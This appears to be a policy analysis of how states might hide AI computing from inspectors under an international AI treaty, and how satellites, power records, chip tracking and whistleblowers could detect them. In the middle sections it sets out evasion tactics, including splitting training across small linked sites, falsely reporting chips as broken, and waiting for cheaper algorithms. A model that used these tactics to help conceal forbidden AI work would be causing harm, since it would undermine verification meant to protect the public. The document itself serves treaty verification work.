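| Route | p | G | L | C | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared site, light monitoring | 30% | 100 | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Declared site, close monitoring | 70% | 100 | 50 | 5 | −10 |
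| Hidden site | 20% | 40 | 50 | 15 | 7 |

Under light monitoring, this state cheats at its declared site. Under close monitoring, it builds a hidden site because that is the best option left, although the site is worth no more than before. The state now gains 7 from cheating instead of 50. If the hidden site cost 25 to build, its value would be −3 and the state would do better to comply.

The state switches to the hidden site when the chance of detection at the declared site passes about 59 percent. Monitoring beyond that point has no further effect on this state, though it would return to the declared site if monitoring fell back below it. If inspectors searched less in order to monitor more, they could make hiding more attractive in absolute terms. Cutting the chance of finding the hidden site from 20 to 10 percent raises that site's value to the state from 7 to 16.

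### Ways around the monitored sites

The simplest way to hide chips is to leave them out of the first declaration. A government can set them aside during negotiations, before it has to report anything. Some chips already lack an accurate sales record. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025.

An operator could also remove working chips from a declared site after the first count and report them as broken. If a site with 20,000 chips reported 5 percent of them as broken each year, and a fifth of those still worked, it would lose 200 working chips a year. Inspectors could prevent this with fairly little effort by requiring that every chip reported as broken be destroyed in front of them.

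A state hiding 10,000 chips could split them among twenty rooms, with 500 in each, and link the rooms over ordinary data lines. Each room would draw about half a megawatt and be harder to notice than one building holding all the chips.

Finally, a government could send engineers and chips to a country that has not joined the agreement, or rent computing there. Inspectors have no rights in such a country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI, is meant to limit this problem. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training and some AI research. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, it is the only one that includes limits on cloud access for non-members. Few outside states could host a large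 project today, because they depend on a handful of foreign suppliers for chips, but they would keep the chips they already have.

### What a hidden project gives up

A training run on a hidden 2 percent of a state's chips takes fifty times as long as it would on all of them. The state also loses access to the open market, so it can't easily call the manufacturer when a machine fails. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay about whether AI companies could keep a breakthrough secret, mentions that training powerful models may also require interactions with many customers, which a secret project doesn't have.

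Money is a weaker obstacle. At $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s cost $300 million, not counting the building and power supply. That would deter a small company, but Iraq spent ten times as much on its nuclear program.

Staff may be the bigger risk. The same essay notes that leaks become more likely as more people know. If each person had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking the secret in a given year, a staff of 50 would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one leak that year, and a staff of 500 would be almost certain to have one. At 0.1 percent per person, a staff of 500 would have a 39 percent chance. A government can lower the risk per person in ways that companies can't, such as isolating its engineers and threatening their families, and Iraq kept its enrichment work from inspectors for about nine years.

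Specialists may also attract attention when they stop publishing or leave well-known employers. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include monitoring where AI researchers work, and both are from MIRI.

### The hidden project in "AI 2040: Plan A"

*AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the American nonprofit AI Futures Project (Axios, *First look*, 2026), includes the most detailed attempt to work out how a hidden project would fare. The nonprofit, known for its earlier forecast *AI 2027*, calls the scenario Plan A because it is recommending it, not predicting it. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040.

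In the Plan A scenario, the two governments take joint control of new chips, locate existing ones and move them all to data centers that each side can audit. *Introducing Plan A*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives the authors' estimate that the governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. They would find most of these in enormous data centers and the rest mainly through customer records.

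In one branch of the scenario, China attempts a covert project anyway. The project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the world's total of some 200 million at the start of 2029. Roughly half of that total goes to AI research and development.

The authors' estimates go higher than half a million. They estimate that if China started diverting chips a year before the deal, and the United States carried out its side competently, China could take between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without leaving unambiguous evidence. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, a reader quotes this range and gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The authors say this figure does not allow for later detection. Alexander's untraced 1.5 percent would be 3 million H100-equivalents.

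The authors argue that so small a project would advance too slowly. They worry most about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up the next. Their best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing makes this process 6 times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same relation holds for larger cuts, a project with R times less computing is slower by a factor of

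6<sup>log₁₀ R</sup>.

The paper gives the relation only for a factor of ten, so the table below is an extrapolation. It compares hidden projects with the 100 million H100-equivalents that the rest of the world uses for AI research.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | R | Slower by a factor of | Range, using 3.5 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 200 | 62 | 18–120 |
| 1.5 million | 67 | 26 | 10–44 |
| 3 million | 33 | 15 | 7–24 |

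If the explosion would take one year with all 100 million chips, a hidden project with 500,000 would take about sixty years. With 3 million it would take about fifteen, which fits Alexander's estimate that the hidden 1.5 percent would take "somewhere north of a decade". At the unfavorable end of the range, it would take only seven years with 3 million. The difference between 500,000 and 3 million matters a great deal because the agreement has to last until 2040.

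The project could also take a shortcut by stealing a trained model from a declared site, or by training its own on the outputs of a better model, a technique called distillation. In the scenario, the governments resume building stronger models in January 2030, once they are confident they can prevent such theft. The authors admit they need better ways to limit what a violator gains from distillation.

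A passage that a reader quotes on the AI Futures Project's blog puts a covert project's chance of victory below 10 percent and concludes that the project would not be worth attempting. The reader objects that China might sign and cheat mainly to slow the United States down. This is a good objection, because slowing the United States would benefit China even if the hidden project achieved little. "Victory" is also a demanding test, since a project could train something dangerous without overtaking the rest of the world.

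Members of the AI Futures Project team had different intuitions about covert projects, and they think further work could significantly improve the analysis. They expect lie detectors and better auditing technology to rule out a hidden project by 2040, but both still need a lot of development.

Plan A also relies on a large growth in declared computing. It would let computing grow and restrict better algorithms, because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to hidden projects. If declared capacity grows tenfold, a fixed stock of 500,000 hidden chips shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.025 percent of the total. This helps if the danger is that the violator overtakes everyone else, but it does not reduce what the violator can build. The additional computing at declared sites is also a risk. The researcher Tom Davidson calls it "dry tinder" because governments could quickly redirect it to forbidden work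 if the agreement collapsed.

### How the threshold changes the problem

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set limits on computation. MIRI's draft is the strictest, banning training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requiring monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. A proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues bans runs above 10<sup>25</sup>. The plans by Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre would both require a license above 10<sup>25</sup> and ban runs above 10<sup>27</sup>.

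At 40 percent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. They therefore reach 10<sup>24</sup> in

10<sup>24</sup> / (4 × 10<sup>18</sup>) = 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days.

The same calculation gives the other entries in this table.

| H100s | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>27</sup> operations |
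|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 58 days |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips could break MIRI's limit in a month, so inspectors enforcing that limit would have to look for very small sites. If the limit were 10<sup>27</sup>, they could ignore a site that size, because even 10,000 chips would need eight years to reach it, and many of the chips would probably fail before then. But the hidden project in Plan A is large enough to break any of these limits within two months.

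A low limit makes the search harder but leaves more room for error. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. If the limit is 10<sup>24</sup>, a training run just over it uses about a twentieth of that computation, and other governments may still have time to respond before the violator builds anything more dangerous. If the limit is 10<sup>27</sup>, the first run that breaks the treaty could already produce a dangerous model.

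MIRI's draft separately limits further training of an existing model to 10<sup>23</sup> operations. This limit would apply if a state copied a legally trained model to a hidden site and improved it there. One hundred H100s could do that much training in 29 days, so the limit would be extremely hard to enforce by searching for hidden sites. Protecting models at declared sites from theft looks more practical.

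Two of the proposals also cap processing speed. Miotti and colleagues set the cap at 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, equal to 10,000 H100s at full speed, and Aguirre sets it at 10<sup>20</sup>, or 100,000. A speed cap lets inspectors object to a large cluster before anyone has used it, but a violator could try to evade the cap by splitting the cluster.

### Splitting a training run between sites

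Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and each takes two bytes. One full exchange of results between sites is then 200 gigabytes. If the sites exchange results after every training step, and a step takes ten seconds, each site needs a connection of at least 160 gigabits per second, which is expensive and fairly conspicuous.

The sites can communicate less if each trains its own copy of the model for, say, 500 steps before they all combine their changes. In this example, the exchange happens every 5,000 seconds and the average traffic falls to about 0.3 gigabits per second, which an ordinary business connection can carry.

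In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tested a method of this kind, DiLoCo, with eight groups of chips. It matched normal training with 500 times less communication, though the models were small. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The chips spent 83 percent of their time computing when spread across continents and 96 percent when all were in the United States. The run took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, enough to require monitoring under MIRI's draft but less than a tenth of the amount the draft would ban.

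The field has moved quickly since these experiments, so a government with good engineers could presumably do better now. Companies have trained much larger models across several data centers. Google did so with Gemini Ultra in 2023, but it owned the sites and could connect them with fast private links.

Splitting a run adds time spent waiting for data, and it usually makes the combined model learn less from each operation, because copies that train separately diverge. This loss tends to grow with the number of copies. Even a large loss would not stop a violator from crossing a low threshold, though. If 10,000 chips in twenty places were 30 percent less efficient than in one building, they would reach the equivalent of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 41 days instead of 29.

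Memory sets a minimum size for each site. With common methods, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs at least 1.6 terabytes, or 20 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A model ten times larger needs at least 200. A state could not easily train such a model by putting a few chips in each of thousands of homes.

Splitting the work among small sites is not necessarily safer for the violator either. If inspectors have an independent 5 percent chance of finding each of twenty small sites, they have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. A single site that they had a 50 percent chance of finding would be safer, unless the chance for each small site were below about 3.4 percent. Finding one small site may also lead inspectors to the others through shared suppliers, staff or data connections.

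### Falling compute requirements

A fixed threshold also weakens as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for language models to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

At that rate, a result that needs 10<sup>27</sup> operations today would need 10<sup>24</sup> in a little under seven years. At the slower end of the range, the drop would take almost twelve years, and at the faster end, just over four. The rate may not continue, and an agreement that restricts research might slow it.

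A hidden project can take advantage of this by waiting. With 10,000 H100s, a training run that requires 10<sup>27</sup> operations with today's methods would take eight years. If the project waited two years, and the number of operations required halved three times in that period, the run would take one year. The project would finish after three years instead of eight, and its chips could stay off for the first two. Inspectors therefore cannot dismiss a small hidden stock of chips just because it is harmless when the treaty is signed.

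This assumes that the project can use the better methods. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader argues that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, which would make a breakthrough on modest hardware unlikely. Another thinks researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that limits on giant data centers no longer matter, and wants governments to restrict how such research is shared, as they do with nuclear weapons research. Plan A instead requires researchers to publish their ideas. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, replies that restricting speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks.

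Publishing algorithmic research and restricting access to it can both help a violator. If researchers publish everything, a hidden project gets the new methods without having to develop them. If only the American and Chinese governments have access, either could secretly use a very efficient algorithm. Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress but describes the likely effect as uncertain. It calls for research on how much progress would slow if governments limited only large experiments.

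As chips improve, a violator needs to hide fewer of them. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that an agreement between rivals that don't trust each other becomes impossible once anyone can train a dangerous model on a university laboratory's hardware, because a few scattered machines could then be enough to train one. He expects this to become a pressing problem within a few decades. The trends above suggest that it could happen much sooner if companies can already build the dangerous model.

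### Would a state that fears AI cheat?

Some participants in the debate over Plan A think the danger of hidden projects is exaggerated. They argue that the United States and China would sign such a demanding agreement only if both feared advanced AI, and a government with that fear has little reason to build it in secret. Few other states could gather 100,000 hidden chips. One participant thinks there is a more than 70 percent chance that spies would uncover a covert project, and that the other side would then probably bomb it.

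The usual reply is that fear of AI has more effect on what the parties ban than on whether they cheat. Each government could gain power from a system somewhat stronger than the agreement allows. If both think AI is very dangerous, they will agree on a lower limit, but each can still gain by exceeding it. A reader discussing the AI Futures Project's scenario adds that a government needs less conviction to sign a mutual ban than to refuse to run a powerful system when the other side might be running one secretly.

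The history of nuclear weapons is only partly relevant. Iraq and Libya joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and pursued nuclear weapons anyway, but neither had reason to think that its own bomb might turn against it. Fear should restrain a government more strongly if it believes it could not control the AI it was building. Fear would do much less to stop a government from training a model slightly above the limit, which its engineers might sincerely consider safe.

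Governments also change their minds. The leaders who signed may lose office, or a military service may continue work they have forbidden. A government willing to comply may start a hidden project as insurance because it suspects its rival has one.

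## How large a data center could be hidden?

Nearly all the electricity that a data center uses turns into heat. A site that draws 10 megawatts has to get rid of as much heat as about 5,000 household heaters running day and night. A government can leave such a site out of its declaration and off public maps, but it still has to power and cool the chips. The equipment for this is conspicuous at a very large site, but at a small one it looks like the equipment on a hotel or supermarket.

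### What shows from outside

Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory in satellite images, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the organization surveys large sites. Cooling units with fans on top stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows beside it. A nearby substation contains transformers that lower the voltage of power from the grid.

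Designs vary, though. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that operators in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates may put the substation indoors. Amazon's standard data centers can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips with no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space. For now, a searcher who relied on cooling equipment alone could miss some very large sites.

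Analysts can also estimate a site's power draw from its cooling equipment. At one building of a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit listed almost exactly the same capacity. In principle, the method can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, which is still accurate enough to distinguish a 10-megawatt site from a 100-megawatt one. But analysts can't tell from the fans what kind of computers they are cooling.

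Electricity records are another clue, because a data center's demand is high and nearly constant, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also have high, nearly constant demand. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, some as large as 500 megawatts. Searchers also need the utility's cooperation to get the records, which are of little use if a site generates its own power.

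A large site is easiest to notice during construction. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Its report describes a 100-megawatt data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where satellite images showed fenced construction yards in May 2024, five months before the company announced the project. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the image gave outsiders grounds to question its claim.

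Images taken during construction can also show the floor layout before a roof covers it. These images are useful if someone later suspects the site. For example, pictures of a building under construction at Nyongbyon revealed a lower floor that North Korea had hidden. Once a data center is finished, its exterior changes little, and parked cars show only that people work there. The Federation of American Scientists therefore considers satellite images good for following construction at a known site but poor for finding unknown data centers.

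### How the signs weaken with size

Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of four sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Ordinary buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | As for 10,000, but about ten times as much | Very few |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or large water-cooled chillers | 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, often a smaller one on the roof |
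| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or concrete pad | 3% of all US commercial buildings, including hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units outside a 12-meter container | 43% of US commercial buildings |

They conclude that sites nobody tries to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and much harder to detect below that. A site with 10,000 fits in about 2,000 square meters, and a row of tall cooling towers would look odd beside such a small building. Their building statistics support this less well than they suggest. They call a cooling tower on a small building anomalous and a chiller unremarkable, but the two are equally common, each found on about 3 percent of the relevant buildings. The better argument is that ordinary buildings rarely have cooling equipment this large.

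The figure of 10,000 comes from a single test. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to identify data centers in satellite images. It recognized every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Since the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the smallest size the program can detect could lie anywhere in that range.

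Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites Clymer tested. If there were ten, a program that recognizes only 75 percent of such sites would still get all ten right about one time in eighteen. Clymer needed sites already known to be data centers to score the program, so the sample presumably contained none that their owners were trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one analysis. They add that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows of.

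Even if the detection limit is right, it is too high for enforcing some of the proposed agreements. Searchers would probably miss a site half that size, and it could reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in two months. Visible signs would be much more useful for enforcing a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, which only far larger sites could reach in a reasonable time.

A data center below the limit will be able to hold more computing as chips become more efficient, because the limit depends on heat and power use. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Omaha site had 199,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026, with 237 megawatts for its computing equipment. By the third quarter of 2028 it projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts, which is 2.7 times as much computing per megawatt. Scher and Thiergart cite a similar long-run rate of improvement, about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt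 building that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 100,000 in five years and look much the same from above. A violator would need the newer chips, so an agreement that controlled them well would prevent most of this increase.

### How Epoch AI finds data centers

Epoch AI, which runs the most detailed public survey of AI data centers, usually starts with a lead from company announcements, news reports, social media posts or other databases. Its researchers then look for the site in satellite images and check it against building permits, air-quality permits for the generators, and company documents.

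For example, after The New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, the researchers looked through images of Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon data center in Indiana. They sometimes find sites they weren't looking for. While searching an Ohio business park for a Meta data center, they found Amazon and Microsoft sites.

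As of 6 November 2026, Epoch AI, a small nonprofit working mainly from public sources, estimates that its survey covers 45 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent. A year earlier the figure was 15 percent, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, so coverage tripled even as companies kept building.

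The survey gives priority to large sites, concentrates on the United States, and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, so the other 55 percent is not necessarily hidden. Many of the chips it missed are probably in places that anyone could find by asking the owner.

The survey is equally unreliable for estimating how many hidden sites a search would find. Epoch AI lists 96 data centers with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment, or about 157 megawatts each on average. The largest by computing capacity, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. These sites are typically more than ten times the size at which Clymer's classifier succeeded, and many of their owners advertise them. Epoch AI warns that it may never hear of obscure sites, and that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing.

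An intelligence agency could search more systematically and take sharper pictures, but it would also be searching for unannounced sites in countries that publish no permits. Nobody has published a test of how far the agency's advantages would make up for these difficulties.

### Why most alarms would be false

Satellite operators sell images for about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, depending on their sharpness and the area covered. Even at $15, one set covering all of China would cost about $144 million. The features of a data center show up only at a resolution of about 50 centimeters or better, so searchers would probably use free, coarser images to find cleared land and large buildings, then buy sharper images of those, though the list of candidates would still be long.

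Suppose analysts screen 20,000 buildings, 5 of which are hidden data centers. Their method flags 95 percent of the hidden data centers and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other buildings.

| | Buildings | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden data centers | 5 | 95% | About 5 |
| All other buildings | 19,995 | 2% | About 400 |

Although the method is very accurate, only about one in 85 of the buildings it flags is a hidden data center. Visiting every flagged building would take an effort comparable to the inspections in Iraq before the 2003 invasion, which covered 411 sites. On some 400 of these visits, the host government could also complain that inspectors were harassing innocent businesses.

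At this point analysts should reduce false alarms before trying to raise the detection rate. Raising the detection rate from 95 to 99 percent would uncover only 0.2 more hidden sites on average, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 2 to 0.5 percent would leave 300 fewer buildings to investigate.

A second check can shorten the list of flagged buildings. If it clears 95 percent of those flagged wrongly and keeps 90 percent of the hidden data centers on the list, about 20 wrongly flagged buildings and 4 hidden data centers remain, which is few enough that inspectors could reasonably visit them all.

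But the second check has to use different evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity records as independent, because a data center disguised as an ordinary building might still draw an unusual amount of power. This assumption is reasonable for detecting hidden sites but less so for ruling out innocent ones. A cold-storage warehouse also has large cooling units and draws power around the clock, so both checks could easily flag it. Delivery records, or someone who has been inside, would be more likely to show that it isn't a data center.

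Ordinary data centers are even harder to rule out because they have all the same features as AI data centers. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centers' electricity use. The share has probably risen since, but analysts who correctly identify an unfamiliar building as a data center must still find out what is in it.

The number of candidates also grows quickly as the hidden site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that millions of businesses in the United States alone each use at least as much power as a 0.1-megawatt site would. A 2 percent false-alarm rate among two million businesses would produce 40,000 wrong flags, more than any inspectorate could follow up.

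### What changes when a state tries to hide the site

A data center is harder to find if its owner expects a search. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think concealing 100,000 would be difficult. They say they have not investigated concealment in depth and are very uncertain. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide individual clusters of 5,000 chips. Each cluster would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and several could work together on one model.

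Wasil and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They consider infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, because the chips give off so much heat. The owner of a hidden site can't avoid producing this heat, but many factories produce it too, so infrared images have the same false-alarm problem as ordinary images.

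Instruments can pick up vibrations from an underground site's compressors and fans, but only from nearby. They are therefore useful for checking a suspected site, but of little use for searching a whole country. Intercepting internet traffic also has limited use, because when chips in one building train a model together, nearly all their communication stays inside the building.

Intelligence services found Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain, before it started operating. But if searchers miss the construction of an underground data center, they will have fewer chances to find it later, because it doesn't release uranium particles as an enrichment plant can.

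#### Data centers under the sea

A state could in theory put its chips on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a large model there and whether anyone would notice.

Underwater data centers exist, but they are small. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft's Project Natick kept a sealed steel cylinder with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, connected to the shore by cable. It drew only 240 kilowatts and contained no GPUs. Fewer than 1 percent of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial underwater data centers off the island of Hainan.

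Teague and colleagues considered an underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The chips alone would need about 70 megawatts, and the whole site 150 to 200. If each capsule used 2 megawatts, which is more than anyone has independently verified for a fully submerged capsule, the site would need 75 to 100 of them, spread over roughly 2 to 9 hectares. Power would not be a serious obstacle, since existing undersea cables carry several times as much, and seawater would cool the chips well.

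Whether the heat would be noticeable depends mostly on how much water passes over the site. The study estimates the rise in temperature as

temperature rise = heat / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of water that mixes).

In a calm lake, 150 megawatts of heat would warm the surface by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when only the top 10 meters mix, which satellites could plausibly detect. In most open coastal waters, the change would be smaller than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. Clouds often block the view, and the satellites that measure sea temperature well have coarse resolution.

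Sound is somewhat more promising. Transformers in the capsules would hum constantly at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the power supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater microphone could pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometers away. The microphone would therefore probably have to be inside the host's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency, so inspectors could not identify the source with a single microphone. An underwater drone with sonar could produce a clear image of the capsules, but a watchful host would probably notice the drone. Teague and colleagues suggest that the parties to an agreement consent in advance to microphones and drone surveys, and note that a refusal would be suspicious.

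Ordinary and radar satellites can't image a capsule 30 meters down, but they can watch the ships and shipyards needed to install it. Only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay power cables of the required size. Ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar images can reveal one that has stopped doing so. Watching ships and shipyards won't help if the state laid the cable before the agreement began or made the work look like an ordinary commercial project.

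Repairs would probably be the state's biggest problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a training run on 100,000 H100s would be interrupted about every half hour. Software can often restart the training, but people still have to replace failed parts and clean or reconnect optical cables. Natick's low failure rate is weak evidence that repairs would be rare, because the sealed atmosphere that protects servers doesn't prevent faults in optical connections.

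A wealthy state could install many spare chips and cables in an underwater data center and accept long delays. Sending repair ships instead would give satellites more to detect. Teague and colleagues therefore judge underwater sites possible but much less likely than underground sites or sites disguised as ordinary industrial buildings, where staff can reach the machines.

The study's case against underwater sites is convincing, but it is less reassuring about hidden data centers in general, because a state has easier ways to hide one on land. The study compares those ways only briefly and does not estimate how large a site a state could disguise.

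### What people and records can reveal

Builders, suppliers, engineers and guards know things about a hidden data center that satellite images don't show. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reviews 28 ways to check that states are obeying limits on AI research. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect secret projects. This is a judgment, not a measured result, but it fits the nuclear record since 1991.

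A verification body could pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects to people who report financial crimes, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher proposes similarly strong incentives, along with anonymous channels and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. A state that breaks an AI treaty may never pay a fine, so the rewards would need other funding.

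National leaders could also publicly order their officials to report secret AI projects, even ones their superiors had approved. The director of the CIA gave a similar order in 1973, telling employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such an order would be easy to give, and rivals could see it. But if the leader had authorized the secret project, few people in that government would believe the order.

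Another established method is interviewing staff, which the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors do at the places they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee interviews to prevent abuse, but an official in the room would also give the researcher a reason to keep quiet. He would also support research into lie detection. Scientists have not shown that current polygraph tests are reliable for screening, so a suspicious result could justify further questions but not an accusation.

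Intelligence agencies could track the specialists. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people are relevant to advanced AI research. The number could be as low as a few thousand if it includes only technical staff at the leading companies, or as high as tens of millions if it includes every software engineer. A project that recruited 300 people from a pool of 30,000 would take 1% of them. Agencies might notice the hiring through payments, communications or conversations with former colleagues. Researchers who continue for ideological reasons may even publish their results.

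Purchases leave records too. Baker suggested in 2023 that inspectors watch for orders of equipment used to build and run data centers. Baker and colleagues note that a data center needs many specialized components besides AI chips, and that the suppliers could disclose documents privately. A single order for industrial chillers would prove little, but combined with a new power connection and an unknown buyer, it could lead inspectors to a building. The missing growth medium led inspectors to Iraq's biological weapons in a similar way.

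Inspectors may occasionally find signs of a hidden data center at declared ones as well. A state with a small hidden site might test new training methods there and then use them on its larger, declared clusters. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code for declared training and look for unpublished methods. They could also test finished models for improvements that the declared work does not explain. Neither check would detect a project that kept all its work on hidden chips.

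Human sources can also raise false alarms. Before the 2003 war, American officials relied on an Iraqi defector who had invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. A rival government might plant a tip to get inspectors into a sensitive building. Scher warns that a system for watching researchers could easily become a tool of political repression.

He expects criminal penalties to deter much of the forbidden research. He informally estimates that total effort on advanced AI research would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, but he calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the rules will be enforced. The estimate is of how much research would continue, not the chance of catching a secret project, and it may not apply to a government that exempts its own scientists from the law.

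Some research needs so little equipment that human sources may be the only realistic way to find it. Scher cites an analysis of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to make around half of the algorithmic improvements used in them. He regards clusters that small as effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a project trying to surpass the best existing models would probably need more chips.

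A hidden project may also need fewer people in the future. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and Scher thinks AI systems may do much or all of this work by the time an agreement takes effect. A state with such systems could run a secret project with mostly computing power and a small maintenance staff, leaving far fewer people who could report it. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem in verifying limits on research, especially if this automation comes before the agreement.

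## How would every AI chip be tracked from the factory?

A state that hides a data center still has to get chips for it. Iraq could extract uranium at one of its own fertilizer plants, but no country can yet make leading AI chips without foreign machines. Inspectors could therefore follow every chip from the factory. They would then learn that chips were missing without finding the building that held them.

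Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centers, but expect tracking chips to be more reliable. They give four reasons:

- As training methods improve, many data centers will be able to work as one, so the size of any single building matters less.
- Hidden data centers may be difficult to detect.
- Chips are closer than buildings to the AI work that an agreement restricts.
- Few companies supply the chips, so inspectors have few places to monitor.

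The argument depends mainly on the small number of suppliers. If a hundred factories made AI chips, inspectors would struggle to track the chips, no matter how hard it was to find data centers.

### Who makes the chips

A chip factory prints circuits onto a silicon wafer 30 centimeters across. It prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, each about the size of a bus, and then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. A packaging plant mounts the die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data fast enough to avoid delaying its calculations. The table combines the main suppliers that Koopmanschap and Barten list with the most important challengers.

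| Stage | Main suppliers | Challengers |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker | A Chinese prototype |
| Advanced dies | TSMC makes almost all of them | Samsung and Intel; SMIC in China, with older machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | CXMT and Huawei in China |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with no rival of similar scale | Amkor, ASE and several Chinese companies |

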